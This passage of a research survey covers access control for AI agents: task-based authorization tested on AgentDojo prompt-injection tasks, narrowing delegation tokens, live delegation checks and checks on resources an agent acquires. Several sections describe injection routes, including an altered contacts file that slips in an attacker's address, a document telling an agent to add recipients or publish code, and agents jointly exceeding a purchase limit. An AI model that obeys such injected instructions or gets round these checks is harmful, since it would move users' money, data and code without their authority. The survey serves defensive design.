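Chase accepts a payment of $300 to the Citi account. If a prompt injection leads the agent to request $301, or to send $300 to someone else, Chase asks the user first. The agent does not keep a general permission to make payments.

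The researchers tested this on 100 tasks in banking, Slack, travel, office work and shopping. They took 95 from AgentDojo, a framework for testing agents against prompt injection, and wrote the five shopping tasks themselves. They also made 634 requests that departed from the tasks by changing an amount or recipient, using the wrong tool or skipping a condition.

| Task descriptions | Completed without asking the user | Off-task requests stopped |
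|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Rewritten to include every detail | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

The 29 tasks that needed the user's help left out details or referred to information elsewhere. In one, the user asked the agent to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels" on Slack, and the rewritten version named two channels. All 29 came from AgentDojo and make up 31% of its tasks, since the five shopping tasks were complete from the start. People's everyday requests are probably more like the originals than the rewritten versions, so users can expect some questions.

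The results were the same when the researchers ran the tests on OpenClaw, with a separate server for each type of service. GPT-4.1 did most of the translation, and three other models also correctly translated every task they were given. The average cost per task ranged from $0.002 to $0.038, depending on the model and type of task. Each service would have to pay for its own translation.

### When a model writes the rules

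This approach depends on a model correctly translating the task into a rule. The researchers argue that a mistake will nearly always block a legitimate request rather than allow an attacker's, which would have to match the faulty rule by chance. This argument is convincing for random errors, but not for misunderstandings shared by the agent and the service. Suppose someone with two contacts named Alex asks for a refund to "Alex". If both models choose the same wrong contact, the payment will match the rule and go through. The researchers avoid this problem by assuming that the task is unambiguous and that the user reviews it carefully.

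Attackers can also exploit tasks that refer to files. If the task is to email "the third address in my contacts file", the mail service can't predict the address, so it asks the user. The agent can avoid this interruption by reading the file first and putting the address in the task, highlighted for the user to confirm. But an attacker who has altered the file can then get their own address into the task, and the email will go to that address unless the user notices.

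A model can also request too much access because it chose a poor plan. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compares two ways an agent could prepare a report from company records: processing approved records locally, or sending a larger set to an outside analysis service. A model might correctly identify the minimum permissions for the second plan, even though the first does the job equally well with less access. Zhou and Zhang recommend looking first for a plan that fits the permissions the user has already granted.

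They also distinguish information from authority. If a user lets an agent send a report to Alice, the agent can look up Alice's address in a trusted directory. But an instruction in a document to copy in Bob doesn't give the agent authority to add him as a recipient. A model that writes permissions from everything it reads could miss this distinction, and prompt injection exploits that mistake.

Task-based authorization also reduces privacy because each service sees the whole task. For example, a bank that handles one payment may learn about the user's travel plans.

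### Tokens that agents can only narrow

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes the Agent Identity Protocol, which lets an agent narrow a token without contacting an authorization server. The token is a chain of signed blocks. Suppose a coordinating agent may search the web, send email and spend $5. When it passes work to a research agent, it adds a block that allows only searches and up to $1 of spending. The research agent can add tighter limits for the next agent, but it can't remove the existing ones, because changing an earlier block would invalidate the signatures.

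The first block also limits how many times agents can pass the work on (three by default). Every later block must give a reason for the delegation. The first version of the protocol has no full revocation system and relies on tokens that expire within an hour.

Macaroons, an older design published in 2014, also let a token's holder add restrictions. But a service needs a secret key to check a macaroon, and anyone with that key can also forge one. AIP uses public keys, which let a service check a token without being able to create one.

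Prakash tested AIP with 100 attempts at each of six attacks, and it rejected all 600. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the attacks but missed agents that passed work on too many times or without giving a reason. This comparison favors AIP, since both of the missed attacks break rules that AIP itself introduced.

In ten runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP added an average of 2.4 milliseconds to a process that took about 2.7 seconds. All the tests ran on one computer, and Prakash hasn't tried AIP in a working business system.

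The spending limit applies to each token separately, so it doesn't cap total spending. An agent with a $5 limit could give ten other agents tokens with $1 limits, and they could then spend $10 in total. Every token would be valid, so other software would have to track the total.

If the coordinating agent misunderstands the task, it may set the wrong limits for every agent after it. Those agents still can't exceed the limits in the first block, but AIP doesn't prevent them from misusing the tools they are allowed to use. The required reason may help investigators afterwards, though AIP checks only that the agent gave one, not that it is true.

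### Checks at the moment of action

A token's permissions stay the same until it expires, even if circumstances change. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, a paper from June, instead keep a live record of who has delegated what to whom. When an agent tries to open a document, the system checks two conditions:

- An unbroken chain of current delegations must lead back to a person who may open the document.
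- The agent must have an active session in the part of the organization that the document belongs to.

If the person loses access or the delegation expires, the next check fails. This avoids the delay between someone removing a grant and the access token no longer working.

In one example, Alice delegates a software project to a planning agent, which gives a second agent permission to read the design document. The document contains a malicious instruction to publish the project's code. The reading agent can't publish the code because it has no access to it, but the planning agent can give a coding agent that access. If the reading agent's summary misleads the planning agent into granting it, the chain of delegations will look legitimate.

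Ibrahim and Li proved that, under their assumptions, the system allows an agent's request only if both conditions hold. They measured its speed on simulated versions of Google Drive and Slack. In the largest Drive test, with 1,000 users and about 786,000 recorded relationships, the median check took just under 7 milliseconds. The average check took 2.2 times as long as it did without the agent rules, because some checks were much slower. The tests didn't include working agents or real attacks. Each organization would also have to define what counts as a narrower permission.

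A live record can enforce shared limits too. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is allowed to buy one item and asks two other agents to buy it. Each agent stays within its own limit, but together they buy two. To prevent this, the system has to reserve the purchase for one agent before either places an order. If the order times out, the system should keep the reservation until it confirms whether the purchase went through.

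The service that performs the action must also receive the full rule. In another of their examples, a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice, but the software converts this into a general permission to send mail. The mail service then correctly accepts a message to Bob, because it never received the restriction.

#### Resources the agent acquires

An agent can also gain new powers by acquiring a resource. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, give the example of an agent allowed to spend $20 on an isolated, read-only cloud computer. The price and order are correct, but the computer comes with administrator credentials and network access. A check on the purchase would miss this because the provider creates the credentials afterwards.

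A system published in September inspects what a new resource can do before the agent can use it. The system activates the resource only if its actual powers, combined with everything the agent already has, fit the rules. This check also covers free resources and refunds. If a provider refunds a $20 purchase but leaves the credentials working, the agent gets its budget back but can't acquire a second set under a rule that allows only one.

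Zhu and Wang tested the system in three ways:

| Test | Legitimate cases | Unsafe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated acquisitions of five kinds of resource | 20 of 20 accepted | 40 of 40 rejected |
| Software containers on a local computer | 10 of 10 started | 10 of 10 blocked |
| Containers requested through parts of the Codex and Gemini command-line agents | 2 of 2 completed | 16 of 16 caused no unauthorized start |

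The researchers chose all the cases in advance, no model selected the actions, and no cloud provider took part. The results therefore show that the software follows its rules in these cases, but not how often it would catch problems in practice. The system also needs accurate information from the provider and control over every route to the resource. If it can't establish what a resource can do, it leaves the resource inactive.

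If the agent misunderstood the task, it might acquire a resource the user doesn't need, and the system would activate the resource as long as the rules allow it. Ibrahim and Li's system has the same limitation, since it checks whether someone has authorized an action and not whether the action makes sense for the task.

#### Asking a user who is away

Some checks will still need a person's decision. South recommends Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), which sends an approval request to the user's own device while the agent continues with other work. The request can include a short explanation of the action, and CIBA also works with structured requests, so the user could see the payee and amount on their phone. CIBA suits rare, high-risk actions, since frequent requests could again lead people to approve out of habit.

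### Decisions by the employer

In the earlier example, MCP's enterprise-managed authorization extension lets an employer's sign-in system approve ChatGPT's connection to Asana. AI Beat (2026) reports that the extension became stable on June 18, 2026, and gives the example of a company with 500 engineers and 12 MCP connectors, which would need 6,000 separate approvals without it.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion*, the sign-in system issues a temporary token, which is a signed statement that a particular user may reach a particular MCP server through a particular client. The protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* still describes individual consent as ideal for consumer applications, where people should control access to their own data.

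The Agentic AI Foundation argues that asking each employee to consent is the wrong model for a company, even when the company has approved the connection. That is reasonable for company data, since employees often shouldn't be the ones to decide who can access it. But employees who never see a consent screen may not realize what an agent can reach, so employers would need to tell them in some other way.

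The signed statement doesn't describe the task, so an agent that misunderstands an employee's request for a summary can still do anything its token allows. A mistake in the company's policy could also affect every employee it covers. The extension therefore works best alongside narrow scopes or checks on individual actions.

### Which of these are standards?

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and a draft can expire without becoming a standard, as the one on incremental authorization did.

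| Work | Standing |
|---|---|
| Rich Authorization Requests | IETF Proposed Standard since May 2023 |
| MCP's enterprise-managed authorization | Accepted MCP extension |
| The signed statement behind that extension | Individual IETF draft in July 2025 |
| Discovery and error messages for structured requests | Individual IETF draft in February 2026 |
| Task-based authorization, AIP and both systems for checking actions | Research proposals |

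*Identity Assertion Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2025) describes the signed statement. MCP has accepted the extension as official, but the draft is not an IETF standard.

Prakash reviewed four other IETF drafts on agent identity from early 2026 and found gaps in each. One proposes an overall model for authenticating and authorizing agents, but its authorization section still contained the placeholder "TODO Security". Another links an agent to its owner but doesn't cover longer chains of agents. A third adds information about agents to signed tokens, but an agent can't narrow a token's permissions without getting a new token. The fourth covers creating and removing agents' accounts. Prakash chose the criteria and was promoting a rival design, but the placeholder shows that some of this work was at an early stage.

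Special Publication 800-162, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a general guide to access control based on attributes such as a person's role or the type of data, and it also applies to agents. South cites it to support separating the software that decides whether to allow a request from the software that enforces the decision. With this separation, a company could change its rules for agents in one place without rewriting every application. In October 2025, an OpenID Foundation working group called AuthZEN was developing a standard way for the two pieces of software to communicate.
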